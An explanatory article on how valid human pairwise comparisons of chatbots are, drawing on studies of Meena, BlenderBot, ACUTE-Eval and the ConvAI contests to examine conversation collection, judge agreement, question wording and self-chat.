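# How valid are human pairwise evaluations of chatbots?

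## What a pairwise chatbot comparison measures, and what makes it valid

A chatbot, or dialogue system, is a program that converses with a person in text or speech. A pairwise evaluation measures how good a chatbot is by asking people, called judges, whether it or another chatbot is better on a stated question. Researchers then report the win rate, the share of comparisons that a bot wins. A win rate of 50% means no measured difference. In much of the research, the judges are crowdworkers, who do small tasks online for pay. A judge may have talked with the bots, but often reads conversations that someone else, called the partner, had with the bots.

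Much of the published evidence on this method concerns two chatbots from 2020. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced Google's Meena, a neural network with 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) trained on public social media conversations. Three months later, *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) introduced Facebook's BlenderBot, which had up to 9.4 billion parameters and extra training on conversations that display personality, knowledge and empathy. Today's assistants are far more capable, so these results are evidence about the comparison method, not about current models.

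Facebook's researchers compared the two bots by showing judges a conversation with each and asking, "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" BlenderBot won 75% of the comparisons. It also won 49% of comparisons against conversations between two humans, a statistical tie, though its developers did not believe they were anywhere near human conversation. These percentages measure how often judges chose BlenderBot, and inferring a bot's quality from them requires assumptions about what the judges saw and what they cared about.

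### Why conversation has no answer key

An evaluator can check whether a chatbot completed a specific task, such as selling a customer the right plane ticket. Open-ended conversation can't be checked this way. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, give the example of a caller who tells an emergency operator about a break-in. The operator could ask when it happened, whether the burglar is still in the house, or whether anyone is hurt, or could promise to send someone. These are all good replies, but they have hardly a word in common. Because nearly every point in a conversation is like this, the *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) calls it impractical to select a finite set of correct replies.

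Researchers nevertheless spent years scoring chatbots against a single human-written reply, using formulas taken from machine translation. The best known, BLEU, compares runs of up to four consecutive words. For each length, it computes the share of runs in the bot's reply that also occur in the human one, then takes the geometric mean of these shares and lowers the score of short replies. If any share is zero, the mean is zero unless the researcher adds a small correction. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one speaker suggests going to see a movie. The human reply on file declines and proposes something active. The bot agrees and mentions a new film about Turing, which is a reasonable reply but scores 0.

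Liu and colleagues also measured how closely such scores match human ratings. Twenty-five volunteers rated five candidate replies to each of 20 conversation openings from 1 to 5, once for Twitter chats and once for technical help with the Ubuntu operating system. Liu and colleagues then computed rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures put the replies in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On Twitter, the correlations between word-overlap scores and human ratings ranged from 0.12 to 0.36. On Ubuntu, no score correlated significantly with the human ratings. When the volunteers were split at random into two groups, the two groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95. The candidates ranged from human-written replies to sentences drawn at random from other conversations, which makes it easy for people to agree, but should also have made the replies easy for the formulas to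 rank.

More reference replies help only a little. Gupta and colleagues collected four more human replies for each opening and scored a bot's reply against whichever of the five it resembled most. The rank correlation for one version of BLEU rose from 0.03 to 0.21, and the best of the eleven scores they tried reached 0.28.

Another substitute is to record how long people keep talking to a bot, as organisers of a chatbot competition have done. Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020) object in *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* that this rewards bots for being habit-forming and is a poor measure of conversation quality.

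### Rating one bot, choosing a reply, choosing a conversation

The remaining option is to ask people, most simply by having a judge rate one bot on its own. Suppose Ana chats with a bot about her camping trip and gives it 4 out of 5, and Ben chats with a different bot and gives it 3. Researchers call these scores Likert ratings. The difference may mean that Ana's bot is better, or only that Ana is a more generous judge. In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) point out that judges differ both in generosity and in how widely they spread their scores, and that the first bot a judge meets affects the scores of the next. The crowd of judges changes too. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) found that ratings depended heavily on the day of collection, so they had to collect them for all their bots at once. Researchers also use different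 scales. In *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, Finch and Choi (2020) surveyed 20 papers and found that the nine that rated fluency used four different scales.

A judge can instead choose between two replies. Say a partner writes that she has just moved to Lisbon and knows nobody. One bot asks which part of the city she lives in, and the other tells her that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal. A lenient judge and a strict judge can both pick the bot that asked, so differences in generosity do not affect the choice. However, a single reply cannot reveal faults that build up over a conversation, such as repetition. Smith and colleagues dealt with this by letting the partner choose after every message and continuing from the chosen reply. As a result, neither bot has a conversation of its own, since each continues a history that the other has partly written.

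The judge can instead read two whole conversations side by side, as in ACUTE-Eval, which Li and colleagues proposed and Facebook used for BlenderBot. Suppose a partner mentions her dog Rex, and a few turns later one bot asks whether she has any pets, while the bot in the other conversation asks how Rex is doing. The judge prefers the bot that remembered. This method lets the judge assess the whole exchange, but the two conversations usually have different partners and subjects, and a dull partner can make a good bot look dull.

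Unlike a rating, a pairwise vote records only which bot the voter judged better, not how good either one is. One bot can win 75% of votes against another whether both are terrible or both are excellent.

### Agreement, sensitivity and validity

Researchers defend a method of evaluation on several grounds that are easy to confuse. One is agreement: how often different judges give the same answer about the same material. Raw percentages flatter the judges, because two people who toss coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

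κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Judges who agree 75% of the time when chance would give 50% have a kappa of 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, can be interpreted in much the same way. When crowdworkers labelled whether Meena's replies made sense, Adiwardana and colleagues found 76% agreement but an alpha of only 0.42.

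Agreement can be lower still between people who took part in a conversation and people who read it afterwards. Finch and Choi took 100 conversations from the Alexa Prize, Amazon's chatbot competition for universities, and had an expert rate chats that users had already rated from 1 to 5. The kappa between the expert and the users was 0.13, rising to 0.22 when Finch and Choi reduced the scale to "low" and "high". The result is only suggestive because there was a single expert, and it doesn't show whose ratings were better, since users knew what they wanted from the chat and the expert could reread it.

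Sensitivity is how readily a method finds a statistically significant difference between two bots, one that chance would rarely produce if the bots were equal. Smith and colleagues tested it by comparing the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot with three close relatives, in conversations where each speaker took six turns. The table gives BlenderBot's win rate when judges were asked which bot they would prefer for a long conversation.

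| BlenderBot against | Rating one bot | Choosing between replies | Choosing between conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same bot with no minimum reply length | 58% | 74% | 77% |
| A much smaller BlenderBot | 60% | 49% | 56% |
| The same bot without its training on conversations | 71% | 93% | 70% |

No method is the most sensitive for every comparison. The bot without conversational training often gave replies that did not fit, and Smith and colleagues suspect that this is most obvious to someone in the middle of the chat. Differences in length are easier to notice when two conversations are shown side by side. Part of the contrast between methods also comes from how the win rates were calculated. To turn ratings into a win rate, Smith and colleagues drew ratings for both bots at random and counted how often BlenderBot's were higher. For reply-by-reply comparisons, they counted a conversation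 as a win if BlenderBot won more of its turns than the other bot, excluding the opening turn. If they had counted those turns individually, the 93% win rate would have been 82%.

Smith and colleagues also assumed that BlenderBot would be the better bot, and treated a win rate closer to 100% in the table as a sign of a better method. But the bots in the top row differ only in reply length. A high win rate there shows that the method is sensitive to length, which doesn't mean it picked the better bot.

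A comparison is valid if its result reflects the quality that the researchers set out to measure. In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. By this definition, a comparison is a valid test of factual accuracy only if making a bot less accurate would reduce its votes.

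Checking this is hard because qualities such as "knowledgeable" or "engaging" are abstract. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that nobody can observe a true score for such concepts and compare the measurements with it. They advise researchers to define the concept before debating how to measure it. Chatbot research had not done so by 2020. Finch and Choi counted 21 differently worded qualities in the papers they surveyed, 11 of them in only one paper, and one paper used "consistency" to mean that a reply was fluent and grammatical.

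Wallach and colleagues also argue that a measurement can be valid in one context and invalid in another, so researchers must re-examine it for each new use. If a pairwise comparison is meant to show which bot people enjoy, a judge who overlooks a false date hasn't made a mistake. But the same vote is misleading if someone cites it as evidence that the bot is reliable.

High agreement and high sensitivity do not protect against this. For example, ten judges might be asked which of two bots is more knowledgeable. One bot states flatly that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the other says hesitantly that it is Canberra. If all ten judges vote for the confident bot, agreement is perfect, and a vote this lopsided would happen by chance only about once in 500 trials (2 × ½¹⁰ ≈ 0.002). But the judges have picked the wrong bot, because they judged which one sounded knowledgeable.

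Adiwardana and colleagues deliberately built a chatbot, GenericBot, that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers judged 70% of its replies to make sense in context, against 62% for DialoGPT, a far more humanlike system. Their judgments were reasonable, since "I don't know" usually does make sense, but that question alone is a poor measure of how humanlike a bot is. When the researchers also asked whether each reply was specific to its context and averaged the two results, GenericBot scored 35% and DialoGPT 51%. Li and colleagues concede that high agreement in their own protocol does not guarantee that judges understand a question as its author intended.

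### Three conditions for a weakness to cost votes

The causal definition of validity suggests where a comparison can go wrong. Between a weakness in a bot and a lower win rate lies a chain of events, and every link has to hold:

1. The weakness comes out in the conversation.
2. The judge notices it.
3. The judge counts it against the bot.

A pairwise comparison can miss a serious flaw in a chatbot, such as a habit of inventing biographies. When a partner asks about a midfielder in the Belgian second division, the bot might make up a birthplace, a youth club and a knee injury that ended his career. If the partner talks only about pets and weekend plans, the flaw never appears. If the midfielder does come up, the judge reads a fluent, detailed answer and has no reason to doubt it unless she follows Belgian football or looks him up. Even a judge who spots the invention may still vote for the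 bot, because she was asked which bot she would like to talk to and this one was pleasant.

Some hypothetical figures show how quickly the effect shrinks. Suppose that footballers come up in 20% of conversations, that judges notice the falsehood in 30% of those, and that half of the judges who notice it vote against the bot for that reason. The falsehood then decides 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3% of the comparisons. If the two bots are otherwise equal and the remaining votes split evenly, the bot that invents facts wins 48.5% of the time, which a few hundred votes cannot distinguish from a tie. Ten thousand votes would give a more precise estimate, but the bots would still seem about equally good. If every conversation included a question about a footballer, and judges noticed and penalized the falsehood at the same rates, the win rate would drop to 42.5%.

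A weakness can also raise a bot's win rate. A made-up career with a tragic injury is more entertaining than an admission of ignorance, and a judge who does not recognise it as false may reward it. Whether the weakness appears in the conversation also depends partly on the bot, as well as on what the partner asks. A bot that responds to the question about the midfielder by asking what the partner is doing at the weekend never produces the false biography.

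## Collecting the conversations: opening line, length, topic and partner

To compare two chatbots, researchers first need conversations with each one. They decide how these conversations open, how long they last, what they are about and who the partner is. Each decision affects which of a bot's strengths and weaknesses a judge sees.

### The short open chat

The usual procedure comes from Google's evaluation of Meena. Adiwardana and colleagues tested bots on 1,477 fixed snippets of conversation but recognised that the choice of snippets biased the results. They therefore also let crowdworkers chat with each bot about anything they wanted. Every chat opened with "Hi!" from the bot and lasted 14 to 28 turns, counting both speakers. Google collected 100 chats per bot, so it had at least 700 replies from each bot to assess.

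When Roller and colleagues adopted the procedure for BlenderBot, they kept the 14-turn minimum and the 100 chats and still set no topic, but had the partner send the "Hi!". Smith and colleagues later fixed the length at six turns per speaker and gave the partner two sentences describing a character to play.

The fixed greeting gives all bots the same start. Without it, one bot might get "Hi!" and another a question about tax law, and the judge would be comparing the openings as much as the bots. The drawback is that a greeting calls for little more than a greeting in return, which uses up a sixth of the material in a chat with only six bot replies. When Smith and colleagues had partners choose between two bots' replies after every message, the first choice did little to separate the bots. BlenderBot did badly on it even against a much smaller related model, perhaps because it replied with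 "Hi" or "Hello" less often. Leaving out this first reply raised BlenderBot's share of preferred replies from 63% to 67% against the version with no minimum reply length.

A minimum length keeps a paid partner from leaving after two messages, and some faults, such as repetition, have time to build up over a dozen turns. Longer chats cost more to collect and give a judge who did not take part more to read. Roller and colleagues collected 100 chats of 28 turns, counting both speakers, and compared the second halves with their ordinary chats. They found no significant difference and concluded that finding one would require even longer chats or judges who read the chats whole.

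A shared procedure also lets researchers reuse old chats. Google had not released Meena, so Facebook compared BlenderBot with the Meena chats that Google had published. These chats were not fully equivalent to Facebook's own. Google had withheld some toxic conversations, and the two teams disagree about who chatted with Meena. Adiwardana and colleagues describe these people as crowdworkers, and Roller and colleagues as employees who knew which bot they were talking to, since some greeted Meena by name.

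Meena's partners wrote shorter messages than BlenderBot's, averaging 8.2 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 16.3. The bots probably caused part of this gap, because people tend to match the length of the messages they receive. But when a version of BlenderBot gave slightly shorter replies than Meena's, its partners still averaged 11.3 tokens. Short messages give a bot less to respond to, so BlenderBot's 75% win rate over Meena may be partly due to its partners.

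The script for these chats fixes only the opening line, the minimum or exact length and, in the version with personas, the partner's character. Partners otherwise write whatever they like. The bot may have a script too. Before each chat, Roller and colleagues gave BlenderBot a random two-sentence persona, such as a video game designer with a son who plays football, and in a third of the chats they also gave it a topic. When the bot talked about its job, it could therefore be elaborating on a line the researchers had given it.

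The procedure includes no instruction to test the bot, and Google never rewarded partners for trying to make a bot fail. Two strangers who have just said hello mostly make small talk. The successful chats that Roller and colleagues printed cover subjects including pets, cooking, yoga, veganism and malls.

### Small talk or an assigned subject

Some researchers explicitly ask for small talk. *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) introduced PersonaChat, a collection of nearly 11,000 conversations between paired crowdworkers. Each worker received a character described in about five short sentences and a brief instruction to chat naturally and get acquainted. At first, workers talked too much about their own characters, so the researchers also told them to both ask and answer questions. Messages were limited to 15 words, and each speaker had to take at least six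 to eight turns.

In one of these conversations, an artist with four children mentions that the family is about to watch *Game of Thrones*. The other speaker asks how old the children are, they joke about popcorn and Cheetos, and it turns out that only the artist watches the show. Neither speaker needs to know anything about the show. This makes data easier to collect, because any two workers can do the task and they can play invented characters without revealing anything about themselves, but it also makes the conversations less useful for finding out what a bot knows.

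Wizard of Wikipedia, a task from the same period, assigns the speakers one of more than 1,200 subjects, ranging from e-books to toga parties, to discuss in depth. One speaker, the wizard, can search Wikipedia and should be knowledgeable and engaging. The other, the apprentice, should be eager to learn. A bot under evaluation plays the wizard.

When conversations have an assigned topic, a bot's knowledge can affect judges' choices, but even in a task about knowledge, judges do not always favor a bot that can look things up. Li and colleagues compared two bots that composed their own replies, one with access to Wikipedia and one without. Judges chose the bot with access as the more knowledgeable in 79% of comparisons and preferred it for a long conversation in 67%. Access made almost no difference for bots that picked their replies from a stock of human-written messages, with corresponding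 figures of 49% and 52%.

An assigned subject may also bore the partner. In 2017, the Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI) had people and bots discuss a random paragraph from Wikipedia. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) reports that not all participants found this engaging. The organisers switched to PersonaChat for the 2018 contest. They got friendlier conversations, but conceded that this was "only a meet-and-greet task" with shallow topics and quick changes of subject.

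Letting the partner choose the subject avoids both problems to some extent. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to name a topic before chatting and to say how they felt about it. Among workers who passed a quality check, 84% chose something they liked and 9% something they disliked. When the experiment, which covered ten bots, was repeated, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.97, even though a bot that is good on dogs may be bad on baseball. The workers rated one bot at a time rather than voting between pairs, but the result suggests that rankings can be stable when people choose their own topics.

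A partner who picks a favourite subject may know enough about it to notice the chatbot's mistakes. This helps if the partner is also the judge. If someone else judges the conversation later, they may miss a mistake unless the partner objects to it in the chat.

### Crowdworkers, volunteers and real users

Most of these studies pay crowdworkers to talk with the chatbots. Researchers can recruit them quickly, and another team can repeat the experiment with similar people. But crowdworkers take part to earn money, and some are inattentive.

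Ji and colleagues checked for this by having each worker chat with five ordinary bots and a deliberately broken one. The broken bot replied with random sentences from other conversations, with some of the words replaced by a stretch of unrelated text. Workers passed only if they rated this bot significantly lower than the others. In three rounds, between 56% and 70% of workers passed. In a chatbot competition that used a similar check, only about 18% of 476 workers passed, according to the *Findings of the First Workshop on Simulating Conversational Intelligence in Chat* (2024).

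Some workers who couldn't tell a working bot from one that talks nonsense may have been lenient or inconsistent raters, not careless conversation partners. But their failure also makes their own side of the conversation suspect. More attentive judges couldn't repair these chats, because the inattentive partner wrote half of each one.

The 2018 ConvAI contest used both crowdworkers and volunteers, who talk to a bot out of curiosity, but discarded the volunteers' results. The volunteers chatted with the leading bots through Facebook Messenger and Telegram, while crowdworkers held 100 chats with each bot, of four to six turns per speaker. The organisers had expected the volunteers to follow the instructions less closely, but many of their chats were senseless, offensive or unrelated to the task. The ratings were also unreliable. One volunteer typed little except "Bye", over and over, and gave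 the bot 5 out of 5, while a coherent chat about dogs and hockey got 4.

Dinan and colleagues had no systematic way to separate the good chats from the bad. They also report that crowdworkers, whose scores alone decided the contest, tended to rate the bots higher than volunteers did. This difference is hard to interpret because the crowdworkers used a scale from 1 to 4, while the volunteers' scores went up to 5.

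A team called Lost in Conversation won with an average of 3.11 out of 4, ahead of the company Hugging Face with 2.68, even though the Hugging Face bot had come first on every automatic score. Dinan and colleagues reread a sample of the chats and noticed that this bot asked too many questions. It had begun a reply with a word such as "what" or "how" 107 times in its 100 chats, compared with 12 times for humans. They tentatively concluded that this had cost it points. The automatic scores were based on one reply at a time, but questions that are good on their own become tiresome one after another, and even hurried, paid partners can bring out this kind of fault.

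People who choose to use a chatbot behave differently again. In *Let's Chat*, Soper, Pacquetet and colleagues (2022) analysed 8,650 spoken conversations from 2021 between Alexa users in the United States and an Alexa Prize finalist. The conversations averaged more than 40 turns, apparently counting both speakers, which is about three times as many as in a typical short open chat. But the median user message was only three words long, compared with 21 for the bot.

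The users also did not stick to getting acquainted. About 35% of their queries were practical, such as asking who directed *Jurassic Park* or telling the bot to sing. In 9% of cases, users ignored the bot's opening question about their day and started on something else. One user, asked about a favourite ice cream flavour, proposed talking about aliens. Some of this reflects habits from giving Alexa commands, and typed conversations may be less abrupt. Still, a bot's success with crowdworkers who politely answer every question does not show that it can cope with users like these.

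Real users seem an obvious choice of partner because chatbots are meant for them. But Smith and colleagues point out that what users want may differ from what the researchers are studying, and that other teams will find the experiment hard to repeat. A company with millions of users can tolerate the difficulty of repeating the experiment more easily than a university can.

### The choice of human baseline

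Researchers often include conversations between two people as a benchmark, and the choice of people matters here too. BlenderBot tied with humans, at 49% to 51%, in a comparison with 100 chats that Google had collected from 21 employee volunteers, who knew they were talking to another person. Roller and colleagues suspect that these conversations were richer and more engaging because the volunteers shared an employer and perhaps knew each other.

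Roller and colleagues then replaced the employees' chats with chats between crowdworkers, who had no such connection. The table shows whom the judges said they would prefer to talk to for a long conversation.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| BlenderBot against Google employees | 49% to 51% |
| BlenderBot against crowdworkers | 56% to 44% |
| Google employees against crowdworkers | 56% to 44% |

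Neither of BlenderBot's results differs significantly from a tie, so there isn't enough evidence to say that it was better than the crowdworkers or worse than the employees. Still, a claim of human parity depends greatly on which humans are the baseline. Facebook could report that its bot had almost caught up with people when the baseline was employees, but could have reported that the same bot was slightly ahead if it had used the crowdworkers instead.

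Judges also decided which speaker sounded more human, and chose the employees over the crowdworkers by 59% to 41%. Everyone in this comparison was human, so people can score well below 50% on humanness. A bot that scores 50% against human speakers has seemed as human as that particular group did in that particular kind of chat.

The crowdworkers' chats came from Blended Skill Talk, a dataset in which one of the two speakers could send lines suggested by bots. Bots may therefore have written some of the "human" lines in the comparison.

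Bots had also nearly tied with humans before 2020. When Li and colleagues compared seven bots with people on PersonaChat in 2019, the humans won only 52% and 53% of comparisons against the two closest bots. One of these was a Poly-encoder, which picks its replies from a stock of human-written messages. A year later, the smallest BlenderBot beat another bot of this design by 71% to 29%, but won only 42% of comparisons with the Google employees. The bots and the chats differed between the two studies, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, the 2019 bot is unlikely to have been closer to human ability than BlenderBot, which clearly outperformed a bot of the same design. More likely, the PersonaChat crowdworkers, with their assigned characters and 15-word messages, were easier to match than the Google employees.

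A fairer baseline would draw the humans from the same pool as the bots' partners, give everyone the same instructions and conceal who is a bot. The 2017 ConvAI contest came close to this. *The RLLChatbot* (2018), an entrant's account, reports that the judges did not know at the start whether they were talking to a person or a program. Humans averaged 3.8 out of 5 for dialogue quality, and the best bot 2.7. In the 2018 contest, crowdworkers gave other humans 3.48 out of 4 and the winning bot 3.11. This design removes the advantage of talking to a colleague. But a bot that scored as well as the humans would have matched them only at the contest's task, which in 2018 was getting acquainted for a few minutes.

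### Self-chat

The cheapest partner is the bot itself, which plays both speakers in a self-chat. Researchers pay nobody to talk to it and can produce as many conversations as they like. Judges then compare the conversations as usual. Roller and colleagues used self-chats to choose between versions of BlenderBot and used human partners only in the final round. They started each self-chat with personas and a few earlier messages. Without these, a bot that always picks its highest-scoring reply would have produced the same conversation every time.

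Li and colleagues checked whether self-chats rank bots in the same order as chats with people. Six of their seven PersonaChat bots kept their order. The exception was the Hugging Face bot from the 2018 contest, which came fourth with human partners, narrowly beating three others, but last in self-chats. Its win rate fell from 55% to 26% against a simple bot the contest organisers supplied, and from 46% to 19% against Lost in Conversation.

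The Hugging Face bot's self-chats quickly degenerated into unnatural text. After a strange reply, a human partner can steer the conversation back by asking what the bot meant or by moving on. In a self-chat, the bot has to answer its own strange reply, and the conversation can get worse from there. The judges were right that these conversations were bad, but no user would ever be in a conversation where the bot talks to itself.

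Self-chats can give results similar to those of human chats. Smith and colleagues used both to compare BlenderBot with three related bots. When judges chose which speaker they would prefer for a long conversation, BlenderBot's win rates in self-chats were 82%, 55% and 66%, all within five percentage points of its results with human partners. The two methods agreed less closely on which speaker was more interesting, where one win rate dropped from 85% to 73%. These bots had much in common, so any oddities of self-chat may have affected them in similar ways. The method failed for the Hugging Face bot, whose competitors had quite different designs.

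A bot could also do well in self-chats by reciting conversations from its training data, since it supplies both sides. Li and colleagues checked for this and found little. For the Poly-encoder, less than 1% of the exchanges came straight from the training data. The highest figure for any bot was about 10%, mostly because that bot opened nearly every conversation with the same greeting and reply.

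Besides being cheap, self-chats can be more sensitive than chats with people. Li and colleagues compared their method with earlier ratings of how engaging speakers were, for nine pairs of speakers on PersonaChat, some of which included humans. Self-chats showed a significant difference in all nine pairs, and chats with human partners in only three. That makes self-chats useful during development for quickly checking whether a change has made any difference. But the Hugging Face bot's lopsided defeats were also highly sensitive results, and they were misleading about how it would do with people.

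## Asking for the comparison: layout, question wording and judges

After collecting the conversations, researchers must decide how to show them to judges, what to ask and whom to ask. Each of these choices can turn a lopsided win into a near tie.

### The ACUTE-Eval procedure

In ACUTE-Eval, a judge reads two finished conversations side by side, each between a person and a different bot. The bots' messages are in two different colours and the human partners' messages are in grey, because the judge should ignore the partners. The judge then answers one question, such as who they would prefer to talk to for a long conversation, by choosing Speaker 1 or Speaker 2, with no option for a tie. Li and colleagues also urge judges to write a short reason for their choice, and discard the votes of anyone who never does.

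Other rules limit the influence of careless or unusual judges. The first pair each judge sees is a test that compares a conversation between two people with one between a person and a weak bot. Li and colleagues throw out the votes of anyone who prefers the bot. They also let each judge cast only a few votes, because this made the results easier to replicate in preliminary trials. No two judges see the same pair of conversations, so one odd pairing cannot sway the result.

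To check the layout, Li and colleagues ran the procedure with the same bot as both speakers. Votes split close to 50–50 on all three questions they tried, so judges do not seem to favour one side of the screen.

A single test pair screens out only about half of the people who click at random. If a fifth of recruits did this and everyone else passed, the random clickers would still cast about 11% of the votes. That would lower a true win rate of 75% to about 72%, which is tolerable. A bigger limitation is that a judge who passes can tell a person from a weak bot, but may be no good at spotting a wrong date or a dodged question.

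A forced choice also hides ties, because a judge who sees no difference must still pick a speaker, and that vote looks the same as a confident one. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) allowed ties in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, a comparison of 28 recent AI assistants with 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose a topic and typed messages that went to two unnamed assistants at once, then compared them on five questions. Only 10% of answers were ties when the question was which assistant was better overall, compared with 65% on trust, ethics and safety.

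Petrova and colleagues suggest that the assistants were about equally safe, or that ordinary chats gave people little basis for judging safety. Without a tie option, these participants would have had to pick an assistant, and many would probably have picked the one they liked better in general. The votes on trustworthiness would then mostly have measured overall preference again.

ACUTE-Eval has one advantage over this live format because its judges read finished conversations. They cannot see how quickly a bot answered or how its text appeared on the screen, and both can affect votes. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) compares chatbot answers that appeared all at once with answers that appeared gradually. Among the answers that people reacted to, the share with a thumbs-up was about 41 percentage points lower for those that appeared all at once.

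### How the questions were chosen

Li and colleagues tried 13 questions about engagingness, interest, humanness and knowledge. The table gives the question they chose for each quality and the alternative that produced the least agreement among judges, with the longest slightly shortened.

| Quality | Chosen question | Agreement | Weakest alternative | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation? | 87.5% | Which speaker is more engaging to talk to? | 82.5% |
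| Interest | If you had to call one speaker interesting and one boring, who is more interesting? | 86.7% | Which speaker is more boring to talk to? | 69.6% |
| Humanness | Which speaker sounds more human? | 76.9% | If you had to guess, which speaker is human and which is a bot? | 71.4% |
| Knowledge | If you had to call one speaker knowledgeable and one ignorant, who is more knowledgeable? | 100% | Which speaker is more well-informed? | 85.0% |

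To get these figures, Li and colleagues put each question to about 20 judges, who all saw the same pair of conversations. One conversation was between two humans, and the other was between a person and a weak bot that tended to repeat itself. They handpicked one such pair from PersonaChat for the first three qualities and one from Wizard of Wikipedia for knowledge. They then kept the question with the highest agreement.

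Agreement here means the share of judges who gave the more popular answer, so it cannot fall below 50%. It is higher than the chance that two judges picked at random agree. If 87.5% of judges choose the same speaker, that chance is 0.875² + 0.125² = 78%.

With about 20 judges, one judge changing their mind moves the figure by 5 points, as much as the gap between the best and worst questions about engagingness. Even the difference between asking who is more interesting and who is more boring could be due to chance. If it is real, the reason may be that some judges clicked on the better speaker out of habit when asked for the worse one.

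The method also favours questions that anyone can answer from a general impression. Judges can tell that a person is more knowledgeable than a repetitive bot without knowing anything about the topic, because the bot sounds stupid. All the judges agreed, but this doesn't show that they would recognise the more knowledgeable of two fluent bots. If Li and colleagues had also tried "Which speaker made fewer false statements?", judges would have had to look things up or guess, and agreement would probably have been low. The method would then have favoured an easier question, even though this one would be better for someone who cares about accuracy.

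Li and colleagues take high agreement as a sign that judges understand a question in the same way, though not necessarily in the way the researcher intended. They leave it to the researcher to word the question so that it measures the right thing.

High agreement on an easy pair also does not mean that people will agree on harder ones. In each of 175 comparisons in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two crowdworkers read the same two conversations, in which language models helped users with tasks. Each worker chose the system that the user would find more satisfying or declared a tie. The two workers gave the same answer 47.4% of the time. When neither declared a tie, they agreed 65.1% of the time, for a kappa of only 0.30.

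Even so, the chosen questions have become a standard. Roller and colleagues used the questions about engagingness and humanness to evaluate BlenderBot, and Smith and colleagues used those two and the one about interest. ParlAI, the software Facebook released for such experiments, offers all three as settings.

Asking judges which bot sounds more human, rather than which they would prefer to talk to, can change which bot comes out ahead. Roller and colleagues trained one version of BlenderBot to avoid its stock phrases, such as "Do you have any hobbies?". This version beat Meena in 70% of comparisons on humanness and 64% on engagingness. The standard version of the same size beat Meena less often on humanness (65%) but more often on engagingness (75%).

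In other cases judges hardly seem to distinguish the questions. When people in Smith and colleagues' study chose between two replies, the win rates were usually similar whichever of the three questions they answered. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the bots were about equally strong on each quality or the workers found the definitions unclear. But when people rated a single bot and saw all three questions together, they marked 70% of BlenderBot's replies as humanlike and only 44% as interesting. Seeing the questions together may have helped people realise that they were supposed to mean different things.

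### One reply at a time or the whole conversation

Smith and colleagues compared five ways of asking for a judgement, three of which were described earlier. In the fourth, people marked each reply of a single bot during the chat. In the fifth, judges compared pairs of self-chats. The table gives the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot's win rates on humanness against the same three related models as before.

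| Method | Same bot, no minimum reply length | Much smaller BlenderBot | Same bot, no training on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two replies | 79% | 54% | 93% |
| Choosing between two conversations with people | 77% | 61% | 54% |
| Choosing between two self-chats | 83% | 55% | 61% |
| Marking each reply of one bot | 52% | 52% | 62% |
| Rating one bot at the end | 59% | 66% | 73% |

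The largest disagreement in the study is in the right-hand column. People who chose between replies found the bot with conversational training more human 93% of the time, while judges who read whole conversations did so only 54% of the time. With about 300 votes, which is typical for these comparisons, 54% is compatible with a tie. A team that used only ACUTE-Eval could have concluded that conversational training did not make the bot seem more human.

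A small part of the gap comes from counting conversations won instead of replies won. BlenderBot won 84% of replies after the first, still far above 54%.

Whether the judge took part in the conversation or read it later probably explains much of the rest. If a partner writes that her sister has just had surgery, and the bot without conversational training replies with a remark about hospital parking, she notices at once because she is waiting for a response to her news. A later judge may skim past the remark, which is one of a dozen messages in one of two conversations. The partner also sees both bots' replies to the same message, which makes the worse one easier to notice.

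People's written reasons support this explanation. Those who chose a reply from the bot with conversational training more often used words such as "follows", "responds" and "acknowledges", while those who chose the other bot's reply tended to mention subjects such as Paris, robots or a bubble bath. Some people evidently picked a less natural reply because they liked something specific in it.

The entry test for this method may also have raised BlenderBot's win rates against two of its three rivals. Before they could start, workers had to choose the better of two replies in four examples. In two of these, the worse reply changes the subject, for instance by bringing up dog walking after the partner describes a bad day. In the other two it is merely curt, such as "Ok. Cool". Workers therefore began the task having just practised rejecting replies that were off the subject or too short, and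 much the same faults set those two rivals apart from BlenderBot.

Choosing reply by reply also shows where in a chat the differences appear. When people were asked which reply they would prefer in a long conversation, BlenderBot's share of the votes rose between its first and sixth replies in all three comparisons: from 40% to 72% against the version with no minimum length, from 26% to 62% against the smaller bot, and from 70% to 89% against the version without conversational training. The uninformative greetings at the start probably explain part of this rise. Smith and colleagues also suggest that people gradually notice a bot's strengths and let them influence later choices.

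Late replies also seem to matter more for the final verdict. Smith and colleagues used people's ratings of each reply from a single bot to predict the score they gave it at the end. Ratings of later replies were generally more strongly related to that score, which suggests that people remembered the end of the chat best. A contradiction in a bot's last message may therefore count against it more than one in its second. But these people scored the bot right after talking with it, and psychologists find that recent impressions weigh most when people judge immediately. The effect may be weaker for judges comparing two written conversations, because they can scroll back up.

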